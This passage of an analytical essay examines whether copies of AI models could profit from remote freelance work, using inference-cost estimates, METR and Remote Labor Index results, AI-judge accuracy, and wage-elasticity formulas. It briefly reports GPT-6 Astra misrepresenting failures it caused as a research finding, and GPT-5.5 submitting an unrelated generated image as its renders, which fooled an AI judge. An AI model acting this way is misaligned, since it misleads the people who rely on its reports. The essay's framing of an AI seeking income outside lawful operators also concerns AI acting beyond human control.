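A seller also wants to recover its training and research spending and make a profit. If many companies sold the same open-weight model, competition would probably push the price down towards the running cost. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that when Kimi K3's weights came out, seven companies were already offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, but most charged the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot. The model's licence may be one reason, since a company that sells the model as a service and takes in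 more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot.

Chip rental prices include the owner's profit. A B300 rents for almost five times what it costs a large owner to run, and an H100 for two and a half times. Those margins change with demand. In SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the H100 index fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025. Since then, the rise of AI agents has made chips scarcer and pushed some rents back up.

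The cost of having an AI do an hour's worth of human work can vary widely depending on who runs the model. A developer running its own model on its own chips pays the least. An outsider must pay the seller's price for a closed model unless it has obtained the weights.

### Ord's case that hourly costs are rising

Today's prices would be a poor guide to future costs if more capable models kept needing more computing for each hour of human work they replace. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* in December 2025. METR's time horizons had grown exponentially for about seven years, but in that time models had also become about 4,000 times larger and were generating about 100,000 times as many tokens per task, so some of the progress might have come from spending more.

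If a task's cost and length both triple, the AI stays as cheap relative to a person as before. Ord therefore looked at hourly cost, which is the cost of doing a task at the model's 50% time horizon divided by that horizon in human working hours.

METR had no simple figure for this cost. It runs each model until more computing stops helping, and sometimes well past that point, so its total spending is a poor guide to how much was necessary. Ord instead used a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The horizontal axis shows the most a model may spend on any one task, and the vertical axis shows the time horizon it reaches within that budget, counting every run that would have cost more as a failure. The line for people is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. Each model's curve rises and then flattens.

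Ord marked two points on each curve:

- The **sweet spot** is where the budget divided by the time horizon is lowest, so it gives the model's best hourly cost. Up to this point, doubling the budget more than doubles the horizon. Beyond it, the returns diminish.
- The **saturation point** is roughly where the curve goes flat. Ord places it where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%, and admits that the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

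The human engineers cost at least $120 an hour. At their most cost-efficient, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to $40, for OpenAI's o3. They cost much more near their limits. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 for two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Grok 4's hourly cost was therefore 0.3% of the human cost at its lowest and 11% at the start of its plateau, while o3's was 33% at its lowest and almost 300% at its full horizon.

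Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend would show what is possible at great expense, and AI that was worth paying for would lag further and further behind it.

Ord acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer ones from the price of o1, an older and expensive model. A later METR chart that counted tokens instead of dollars showed a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others. Ord therefore warned against relying too heavily on the finding that some models cost as much as people. Without the cost estimates for o3 and GPT-5, little of the upward trend remains.

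### A recount using individual tasks

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's public data reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Ord's. Ord had read costs off a chart of budgets. The reanalysis instead estimated what each model cost on each task by multiplying the tokens it used by the average of its input and output prices, then divided the result by METR's figure for what a person would have cost.

For each model, the author took the tasks it had solved that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its 50% time horizon. The median cost ratio for current frontier models was about 3%, and it had not risen from one generation to the next, even as horizons went from minutes to hours. Successes on longer tasks had somewhat lower cost ratios than successes on shorter ones, probably because the few long tasks a model can solve tend to be the cheap ones.

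The author also asked how fast progress would have been if nobody had been willing to spend much. This calculation uses an affordable time horizon, the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of both solving and keeping under a cost cap. The chance of doing both is

**P(solves the task) × P(cost is under the cap, given that it solves the task)**

The first probability falls as tasks get longer, while the second rises slightly, so the author fitted a separate curve to each. The affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months with no cap, with a cap of a quarter of human cost, and with a cap of 1/32 of human cost ($3.75 if human work costs $120 an hour). Some models dropped out under the tightest cap, but enough recent ones met it that the doubling time stayed about the same.

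The disagreement with Ord comes largely from which tasks a budget has to cover. Suppose a model always spends $1 for each hour a task would take a human, and solves most one-hour tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and a few eight-hour ones. Its time horizon is about two hours. METR's method fits a curve to all the results, so the eight-hour successes lengthen the horizon. With a budget of $2 per task, those successes would count as failures and the horizon would be shorter. Getting the full two-hour horizon requires a budget of $8 per task. Dividing $8 by two hours gives $4 an hour, four times the rate the model actually spends.

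GPT-5, for example, had a median cost of $1.29 on the one- to two-hour tasks it solved, but Ord's method gives a horizon in that range only with a budget of over $10. Beyond $10, most of the further increase in GPT-5's horizon came from solving tasks of four to sixteen hours. Across the models in the reanalysis, a version of Ord's method overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64. Because the error varies this much, it could also create a false trend or hide a real one.

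This objection seems convincing, at least for estimating c. A seller of work pays only for what each job uses, so a high limit adds nothing to the cost of jobs that don't reach it. Ord's figures are better suited to finding the longest horizon a model can achieve and how much to budget for the hardest tasks. Ord commented on drafts of the reanalysis but does not appear to have published a reply.

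The main problem with the 3% figure is that it covers only tasks the models solved, and at a 50% time horizon they fail about half the time. An operator also has to pay for failed attempts, so the cost per accepted job will be higher than 3%. Including failures raised the median ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but barely changed it for most other models. At the 80% time horizon, where leaving out failures skews the sample less, ratios were still well below 1 and showed no upward trend.

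Other limitations could push the estimate in either direction. The runs were meant to solve the tasks, not to save money, so better instructions might have made them cheaper. The agent software also differed from model to model. METR recorded only total tokens for most runs, so the estimate assumes an even split between input and output, which was roughly right on the few tasks with exact costs. Developers may also have trained their models on material resembling the benchmark, and if so, the models would probably cost more to run on unfamiliar work. Most of these limitations affect the 3% figure more than the finding that it hasn't been rising, so the author puts more weight on the trend.

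### Whether costs will stay low

An AI model can cost more to run because it is doing a larger job, which would also have cost more in wages, or because its cost has risen relative to the wages for the same job. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks*, Greenblatt argues that only the second is a concern, because only it brings the cost of AI closer to that of human labor. Greenblatt suspected that progress in 2025 mostly came with larger jobs, with some exceptions such as the models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post's charts use invented data, but the reanalysis of METR's tasks later supported the same view with real data.

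A comment on Greenblatt's post raises a problem that applies to both. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and success criteria, but an engineer on a real four-hour job spends much of the time working out what to do, using knowledge of the product and its users. An AI without that knowledge may use many tokens on wrong approaches, so its costs could grow faster than the size of the job. Many freelance clients also give vague instructions, so the cost ratio on paid work could be well above 3% even if METR's figures are accurate.

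A model that is too expensive when it first appears may not stay that way. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that Ord's chart includes only models that were the best available when they came out. The cost of getting the same ability from later models falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

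That is much slower than the fastest declines in Epoch AI's earlier work, which reached 900-fold a year. Epoch AI now considers those figures poor evidence on this question because they left out reasoning models and probably partly reflected models that were unusually good at benchmarks. It also warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle, so benchmark scores may exaggerate how quickly useful work gets cheaper. But even if costs fell only fivefold each year, o3's $350 an hour would be $70 after one year and $14 after two.

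### Running costs in the generous and cautious cases

The cost ratio depends on the human wage used for comparison. If METR's human costs are close to the $120 an hour that Ord read from the chart, a ratio of 3% means inference costs about $3.60 an hour. Compared with a freelancer who charges $30 an hour, the same inference has a cost ratio of 12%. The cautious case breaks even at 8.75%, so a copy charging the freelancer's rate would lose about 98 cents an hour in that case. At GPT-5's median cost of $1.29 for one to two hours of work, it would make a profit.

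In the generous case, any of the models discussed here would earn more than it costs to run. GPT-6.2 Astra, at $9.80 an hour, would still leave about $90 an hour after running costs, so an operator would probably choose the best model available even if it cost several times as much as the next best.

With the cautious case's pay, billable hours and fees, a copy collects $5.25 per running hour if clients accept everything it delivers, and proportionally less if they don't. The two most expensive models would lose money even with full acceptance, because each costs more than $5.25 an hour in the example. Kimi K3, bought by the token, would break even if clients accepted 83% of its work. GPT-6.2 Sol would break even at 47%, or slightly more with the charge for stored text. DeepSeek V4 Pro on well-shared rented chips would break even at only about 5%, so for a poorly paid copy, a cheap model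 that fails often could be more profitable than an excellent one.

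## How much of the work would be accepted and paid for

When running a copy costs only a few percent of a human wage, the copy's income depends far more on how much of its work clients accept than on the price of inference. The two matter about equally only when the inputs are similar to those in the cautious case.

A copy that often fails can try a job several times before the client sees anything. If each attempt has a one in three chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good is 70% with three attempts and 98% with ten. But the copy has to choose which attempt to deliver. If it can't tell good work from bad and picks at random, the client still gets good work only a third of the time, and ten attempts cost ten times as much as one.

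Programs are fairly easy to test, so retries work well for them. A METR review of ways to measure AI ability cites AlphaCode, an early programming system that solved almost no problems on its first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. The same review quotes Brown and colleagues (2024), who found that without an automatic check, the common methods of picking the best attempt stop improving after several hundred attempts. A person has to check work such as a logo or a floor plan, because it has no automatic test.

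### A constant chance of failure

Ord proposed in 2025 that an AI agent working on a long task has the same chance of failing in every stretch of work, however far it has already got. Its success rate then falls with the length of the task in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

**success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)**

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and h is the half-life, or 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour ones.

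If each attempt is independent and someone can recognise a success, the agent needs on average 1 ÷ success attempts to get one, so

**expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success**

A rough model from February 2026 combined these two formulas. It assumed a half-life of 5 hours, 80 agent steps per hour of human work at about 22 cents a step, and a person who costs $150 an hour. It also made each step cost slightly more on longer jobs, because the agent has a longer record to reread, and added a small charge for oversight.

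| Length of job | Success per attempt | Expected attempts | Cost with AI | Cost with a person | AI cost ÷ human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87% | 1.1 | $43 | $150 | 0.28 |
| 8 hours | 33% | 3 | $597 | $1,200 | 0.5 |
| 16 hours | 11% | 9 | $3,286 | $2,400 | 1.4 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | 256 | $243,000 | $6,000 | 40 |
| 80 hours | 0.002% | 65,536 | $124 million | $12,000 | about 10,000 |

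Cheaper inference does not help much at the bottom of the table, because the price of a step only multiplies the cost, while the half-life is in the exponent. Raising the half-life from one hour to five cuts the expected number of attempts at an eight-hour job from 256 to 3, which reduces the cost more than any plausible price cut would.

In this model, dividing a long job into short ones greatly reduces the work needed, provided that someone checks each piece. A 24-hour job takes 28 attempts on average, or about 670 human-hours of work. If the agent does the job as twelve two-hour pieces and repeats only the pieces that fail, it needs about 32 human-hours. The model's author warned that the agent loses context between pieces, and that some work, such as planning or original research, is hard to divide.

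### The revised model

The author revised the model within days, after Ord pointed to a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton found that an agent's chance of failing may fall as it gets further into a task. The revised formula adds one number, k:

**success = 0.5^((t ÷ h)^k)**

With k = 1 this is the original model. With k below 1, failures cluster near the start, and an agent that gets through the early part becomes more likely to finish. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. Both formulas fit the data about equally well, and they differ mainly on long tasks, for which there are few measurements. Ord thinks Hamilton is probably right.

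The author used k = 0.7, which raised the success rate on a 40-hour job from 0.4% to 5% and lowered the cost of inference from tens of times the cost of a person to 2.3 times.

The revision also corrected the cost of checking. The original model added about $90 of oversight to the eight-hour job and hardly any more to the 40-hour job, even though someone would have to go through 256 attempts at the 40-hour job to find the good one. In the revised model, a person reviews every attempt, which takes a fifth of the job's length. At $150 an hour, review adds $30 for each human-hour of work attempted, more than the $17.60 for inference. With review included, the eight-hour job cost 83% as much as a person and the 40-hour job 6.2 times as much.

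Models have improved since February. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. This suggests that the best models had reached roughly 16 hours by then, and newer ones may well be past it. The table reruns the example with a half-life of 16 hours. It keeps the cost of a step fixed, so the constant-failure figure for 40 hours is 30 here instead of the 40 above.

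| Half-life | k | Length of job | Success | Inference ÷ human cost | Inference and review ÷ human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1 | 8 hours | 33% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| 5 hours | 1 | 40 hours | 0.4% | 30 | 81 |
| 5 hours | 0.7 | 8 hours | 38% | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 5 hours | 0.7 | 40 hours | 5% | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| 16 hours | 1 | 8 hours | 71% | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 16 hours | 1 | 40 hours | 18% | 0.66 | 1.8 |
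| 16 hours | 0.7 | 8 hours | 65% | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 16 hours | 0.7 | 40 hours | 27% | 0.44 | 1.2 |

In less than a year, AI has gone from far too expensive to roughly competitive for a week-long job. The choice between the two formulas also matters much less now, because 40 hours is only 2.5 half-lives. If an hour of work cost $9.80, as it did with GPT-6.2 Astra in the earlier example, instead of $17.60, the last figure would fall only from 1.2 to about 1.0, since most of the cost is for review.

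The model's assumption that each attempt is independent makes retrying look more useful than it is. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed group, so even with perfect checking it could raise the share of finished tasks from around half to at most around two-thirds.

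METR's tasks are also tidier than paid work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole, as clients do, instead of running tests on it.

### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, comes much closer to measuring an acceptance rate. Its developers collected 550 finished projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept 240, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files, the professional's finished work, and the time and price. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633.

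An agent gets the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Three trained reviewers then compare the result with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The benchmark's automation rate is the share of projects that pass, and it is the closest available measure of the acceptance rate in the formula.

When *Remote Labor Index* came out in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Almost half of the failures involved amateurish quality, and over a third involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped too early. Some agents delivered corrupt or empty files, and others drew a house that changed shape from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

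The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. No developer appears to have published a higher score since.

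Some of the increase comes from a better setup for the agents. In the original tests, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving each one up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It had also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. An operator trying to earn money could do the same, so the later scores are the better guide to income, but the increase overstates how fast the models themselves have improved.

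The projects were worth $143,991 in total. Scale Labs defines "dollars earned" as the total price of the projects an agent completes successfully, but its leaderboard ranks agents by automation rate. If the successful projects were of average value, completing 41.3% of them would be worth about $59,000, and completing 2.5%, the October 2025 rate, about $3,600. The true totals would be lower if agents succeed mainly at the cheaper projects.

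The prices also allow a rough check on whether the work would be profitable. At 15.8% acceptance and the average price, Fable 5 would have collected about $100 per project attempted, before fees. It would have made a profit only if it spent less than that on average, and its budget allowed up to $150. At the median price of $200, it would have collected about $32 per attempt. At 41.3% acceptance, those figures rise to about $261 and $83.

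With an acceptance rate of 41.3% and the cautious case's other inputs, a copy would make a profit of about 17 cents an hour at the placeholder running cost of $2 an hour. Under July's conditions, with an acceptance rate of 15.8%, it would have lost $1.17 an hour. Fable 5.2 itself costs too much to run at the cautious case's pay, but at $100 an hour, with every hour billable and no fees, it would make a profit of about $32 an hour.

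The automation rate is an average over many kinds of work, so an operator whose AI bid only for the kinds it does well would have a higher acceptance rate. The standard is also strict, because some clients would accept work a little worse than a professional's if it were cheaper or came back within the hour. However, the benchmark leaves out projects that involve dealing directly with the client, such as tutoring or customer service, and a freelancer has to deal with clients to get any work.

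### Length is not what makes freelance work hard

The Remote Labor Index results also raise a problem for the half-life model. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the professional had taken, and found that the agents' success rate did not fall as projects got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. Current agents cannot transcribe music well, though it may take a skilled person little time. But in a few minutes they can finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

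This probably means that the half-life formula should not be used outside software and similar fields. For varied freelance work, the acceptance rate depends more on the kind of job than on its length. An AI looking for income can therefore choose long, well-paid jobs of a kind it can do. Retrying failed jobs is less useful, since an agent that cannot transcribe music will fail the second time as well.

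### Whether an AI can check its own work

The Center for AI Safety tried to automate checking with an AI judge that opened both sets of files in the proper applications and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The Center set the judge's threshold so that its decisions matched those of human reviewers on earlier models, then tested it on two newer ones.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge | Highest possible share of the judge's picks that people would accept |
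|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 44% |

The last column assumes that the judge passed every project that people passed. If an operator had delivered only GPT-5.5's approved work, about two-thirds of it would still have been refused. The filter is valuable because it could raise the acceptance rate from 6% to as much as 35%, but the operator would pay for more than five finished projects for each one delivered.

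One of GPT-5.5's architecture projects shows why the judge accepted so much flawed work. The task was to produce a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't based on the model. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to notice this, and operating professional software is one of the things current agents do worst. The judge therefore tends to miss the problems that the worker couldn't solve.

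### Self-contained tasks and an employer's standard

AI did much better in 2025 on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, than on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval covers 44 occupations, with tasks created by professionals who had an average of 14 years of experience. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, reports that human raters preferred Claude Opus 4.1's work to the professional's in 47% of cases, a figure that may include ties. At about the same time, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%.

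The newsletter attributes the gap largely to the instructions. GDPval's tasks are self-contained and come with detailed specifications, while freelance clients often leave out details they think are obvious. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index and concluded that the tasks in both are too well defined for a high score to mean that an AI could take over a whole profession.

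An employer's own work is a harder test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as they would a colleague's work. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of their work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models.

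A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including those two, met the standard for an employee. Work that is two-thirds right may save a colleague a lot of time, but a client who receives it from a freelancer asks for changes or rejects it. If the client asks for changes, the copy may still be paid after another round, but it has to run longer for the same fee.

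The threshold also means that a modest improvement in the model can raise acceptance in a given line of work from almost nothing to nearly everything. Hong and colleagues, for instance, dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

### When more spending stops helping

Some paid work has no pass mark, and the client pays for improvement. In July 2026, METR studied this kind of work using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

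METR first estimated the cost of an improvement made by people. Two leading contributors said they had spent an average of 24 hours on each of six improvements, which together made training about 10% faster. METR used these interviews and an AI's reading of the contest's records to estimate that each 1% gain takes about 16 hours of work, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

It then let six models work on the same problem for up to five days, with up to $10,000 each for inference and chips. It proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the agent. The agent is a better buy than the person only below that budget.

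GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, because their apparent gains turned out to be noise when METR reran their solutions. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the other changes worked only because they fitted the contest's exact finishing line.

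These figures are rough. If a 1% gain costs $1,000 of human work, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also thinks its set-up wasted money, since experiments took up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. The newest models METR tested were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and the best current models could do considerably better, as they do on the Remote Labor Index.

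The agents made their gains early and then slowed down, whereas people kept finding improvements at a fairly steady rate. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement and soon runs out of them. If so, a second copy hired for another $3,000 would mostly find the same improvements as the first. A client with a hard problem may therefore have good reason to pay for one copy but not for a hundred.

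### What remains if the AI is human-level

All of these tests measure present models, and a human-level AI would, by assumption, avoid most of the failures. It would deliver truncated videos or childish drawings no more often than a competent professional does, and it could transcribe music and find new kinds of improvement to a training program.

Checking would also become much cheaper, because reviewing is itself remote work that another copy could do for the price of inference. In the example 40-hour job with a half-life of 16 hours and k = 0.7, replacing the $150-an-hour reviewer with a copy lowers the total cost from 1.2 to about 0.5 times the human cost.

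That saving depends on the second copy noticing what the first one missed. Suppose a worker gets half its jobs right and a checker passes all the good work but catches only a share d of the bad. The share of delivered work that is good is then

**0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − d))**

If the checker catches 90% of failures, clients get good work 91% of the time. In the revised February model, an AI checker is assumed to share half of the worker's blind spots and catch only 45% of failures, which lowers the figure to just under two-thirds. The one-half was a guess, and nobody seems to have measured how many blind spots copies of a single model share.

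Some evidence suggests that even different models often make the same errors. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* tested how well agents follow company policies. When models from two developers both failed a task, they made at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells AI data and testing services, so it has some commercial interest in the finding, and the tasks cover a narrow kind of work. But copies of one model have the same weights, so they would presumably share more errors than models from rival companies do, even if their work met a human standard on average.

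Errors shared by all the copies need not lower the average acceptance rate, but they make income less steady. A million freelancers who each misread one brief in twenty would misread different ones, whereas a million copies might all misread the same kind of brief in the same way. Once clients noticed, the copies could lose all work of that kind within a week.

Missing context would also remain a problem. METR compares its time horizons to what a new hire or outside contractor could do, since neither knows the project's history. A human-level copy starting with a new client would not know that history either, and would have to ask questions or guess. Over time it might do better than a person by keeping full notes on each client and passing them to other copies, but its first few jobs would go no more smoothly than a competent newcomer's.

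Ability also doesn't stop clients from changing their minds, disagreeing about what they asked for, or refusing to pay for good work. Human freelancers lose income this way too. The Remote Labor Index does not measure how much, because it includes only professional work of an accepted standard, which in effect gives people a score of 100%. The generous case also assumes 100% for the AI, which is more than any freelancer could count on. The cautious case assumes 50%, which is probably too low for a fully human-level AI, since Fable 5.2 already scores only a little less.

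## What remote work pays and how pay would respond to many copies

If clients accept a copy's work, its income depends on what an hour of that work is worth to them. The generous case uses the rate from Carl Shulman's 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, $100 for every hour of the year, or $876,000 a year.

Most of that income comes from the number of hours worked. A person working 2,000 hours a year at $100 an hour earns $200,000. Shulman's AI works 4.4 times as many hours because it doesn't sleep or take holidays and always has a job to do. The assumption about skill is more modest. Millions of Americans already earn over $100 an hour, and Shulman mentions some, such as new researchers at OpenAI and senior executives, who earn over $1,000.

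Shulman's calculation values work at today's wages and doesn't predict what anyone would pay for it. He estimates that sunlight could power about 50,000 brain-equivalents for each living person, and that each person's share would do over $50 billion worth of skilled work a year. For eight billion people that comes to over $400 quintillion a year, more than three million times the world economy's current annual output. A rate of $100 an hour may be reasonable for the first copy, but it is a poor guide to what the hundred-millionth would earn.

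### What clients spend now

Freelance platforms are the easiest remote-work market for a newcomer to enter, but also the smallest. Clients spend about $4 billion a year through Upwork, the largest platform, and roughly $1 billion through Fiverr. Employers spend far more on staff who work entirely from home. About a tenth of US employees do, and if they earn a tenth of the country's roughly $12 trillion in annual wages, they earn $1.2 trillion a year. The true figure is probably higher, since office work pays better than average.

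Many more people could work remotely than do. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman found during the 2020 pandemic that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home, and that those jobs accounted for about 46% of wages. In an analysis for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett had GPT-4o sort the individual tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and it classed 34% of them as remote. But the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations.

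Barnett suggests that the two results differ because the pandemic lowered standards for what counted as doing a job from home. The 13% matters as much as the 34% for an AI's earnings, because in most occupations a copy could do only part of the job, and the employer would have to reorganise the work before buying that part separately.

The table shows how many copies each market could support at $50,000 a year, or about 2,000 hours at $25 an hour, if the copies took all existing spending. The last row is a rough guess that assumes 600 million people worldwide, about a sixth of all workers, have jobs they could do remotely and earn a third of the world's wages.

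| Market | Yearly spending | Copies at $50,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Upwork and Fiverr | $5 billion | 100,000 |
| Fully remote US jobs | $1.2 trillion | 24 million |
| Remote tasks in all US jobs, at Barnett's 34% | $4.1 trillion | 82 million |
| US jobs that people could do from home, at 46% of wages | $5.5 trillion | 110 million |
| Jobs worldwide that people could do remotely | $20 trillion | 400 million |

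For Karnofsky's 300 million copies to earn $50,000 each, they would have to bring in $15 trillion a year, which is more than all US wages and about an eighth of world output. If that money came from existing budgets, it would take up three-quarters of the pay in the last row. Yet $50,000 a year is low for an AI that runs 24 hours a day, since it works out to $5.70 an hour. On the generous case's terms, fewer than 6,000 copies would earn everything clients spend on the two freelance platforms.

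### How pay falls as copies arrive

Clients buy more work when it gets cheaper, so the copies would not have to replace people one for one. Suppose that L people now do a kind of work at a price p₀, and that N copies join them, each doing as much as one person. If a 1% cut in price leads clients to buy about e% more, the price at which everyone finds work is

**p = p₀ × (L ÷ (L + N))^(1/e)**

Economists call e the elasticity of demand. The table applies the formula to 300 million copies, with pay starting at $50,000 a year.

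| Elasticity (e) | Fall in pay, L = 1 billion | Copies' total income | Fall in pay, L = 10 million | Copies' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | $8.9 trillion | 99.9% | $16 billion |
| 1 | 23% | $11.5 trillion | 97% | $480 billion |
| 2 | 12% | $13.2 trillion | 82% | $2.7 trillion |

When e is 1, clients spend the same total, p₀ × L, however cheap the work becomes. The copies receive N ÷ (L + N) of that total, so their combined income can approach p₀ × L but never exceed it. If they compete with 10 million people who each earn $50,000 a year, the limit is $500 billion a year, even for a trillion copies.

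The copies' total income has no limit when e is above 1, because total spending keeps growing as the price falls. When e is below 1, adding copies eventually reduces their total income. If e is 0.5, for example, that income peaks at a quarter of p₀ × L, when there are as many copies as people.

The choice of L matters more than the choice of e. L is the number of people whose work the copies can do, so it depends on how versatile the AI is. Copies of current models would compete in a few fields, such as programming and writing, while copies of a human-level AI could spread across all remote work and switch fields whenever pay fell in one. L would then be closer to 600 million, and if e is 1, 300 million copies would lower pay by a third.

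A copy that runs all year does the work of 4.4 people on 2,000 hours each. If all its hours are billable, 300 million copies count as 1.3 billion workers, and pay falls by 69%. An estimate of earnings that counts the extra hours must therefore also use the lower pay. Copies that lawful companies run also count towards this total, so pay would already have fallen by the time a later AI started work.

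A profit-seeking operator would stop adding copies well before pay fell to the running cost. If one operator controlled all the copies and e were 1, the most profitable number would be

**N = L × (√(p₀ ÷ c) − 1)**

At $25 an hour and the placeholder running cost of $2, this is about 2.5 copies for each human worker, ignoring fees and rejected work. With L at 10 million, the operator would make about $257 billion a year from 25 million copies. If it ran 115 million, pay would drop to $2 an hour and the profit would disappear. Separate operators would probably run more than 25 million in total, since each would gain from adding a copy while the others bore most of the loss from lower pay.

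### Whether demand would grow

The formula assumes that clients' needs stay the same and only the price changes. Shulman gives a historical example that fits this assumption fairly well, but also a reason to expect human-level AI to be different. In the example, "computer" was once a job title for people who did arithmetic. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic as those people did, but nobody pays a billion times their wages for it, because extra arithmetic became less and less valuable while everything else stayed scarce.

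Shulman estimates that each doubling of computing power raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling, or roughly 15%. If nothing else had increased demand, this would imply an e of about 1.25 when copies greatly outnumber people. Demand also grew for other reasons, so the true figure is probably lower.

Shulman expects revenue to rise much more steeply once AI can do most kinds of work. When a country's population doubles, its output also roughly doubles once it has built the extra houses and machines, because the newcomers can do every kind of work that is needed. But remote workers can't do everything, so it matters how well remote work can replace work done in person.

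Barnett's estimate for Epoch AI depends on exactly this. It uses a standard production function, in which output Y depends on remote work R and in-person work M:

**Y = A × (α × R^ρ + (1 − α) × M^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ)**

Here A is the level of technology and α is the weight of remote work, which Barnett sets at 34%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If σ is below 1, remote work's share of the economy would shrink, as farming's share of the US economy fell to 1–2% when machines made farming much more productive. If σ is above 1, its share would grow, as the textile industry's share of the British economy did during the Industrial Revolution when machines made cloth cheaper.

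Barnett's main evidence for a high σ is the pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to remote work, yet output fell by only about 9%, even though many other people stopped working altogether. Fitting the model to US data since 2008 gave a σ of 12.9, though Barnett warns against relying on the exact number. Barnett also uses research on how well skilled workers can replace unskilled ones, which suggests a σ of about 4 after allowing for publication bias. The pessimistic value of 0.5 comes from studies of food, which people can hardly replace with other goods.

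Barnett finds that with 100 to 1,000 times as many remote workers, US output roughly doubles if σ is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold if σ is 10. Barnett considers the second outcome more likely, and assumes in both cases that half the people who lose remote jobs move into in-person ones.

The copies' income differs from output. In this model, pay for remote work is proportional to (Y ÷ R)^(1/σ). The table uses Barnett's 34% and, for simplicity, holds in-person work fixed.

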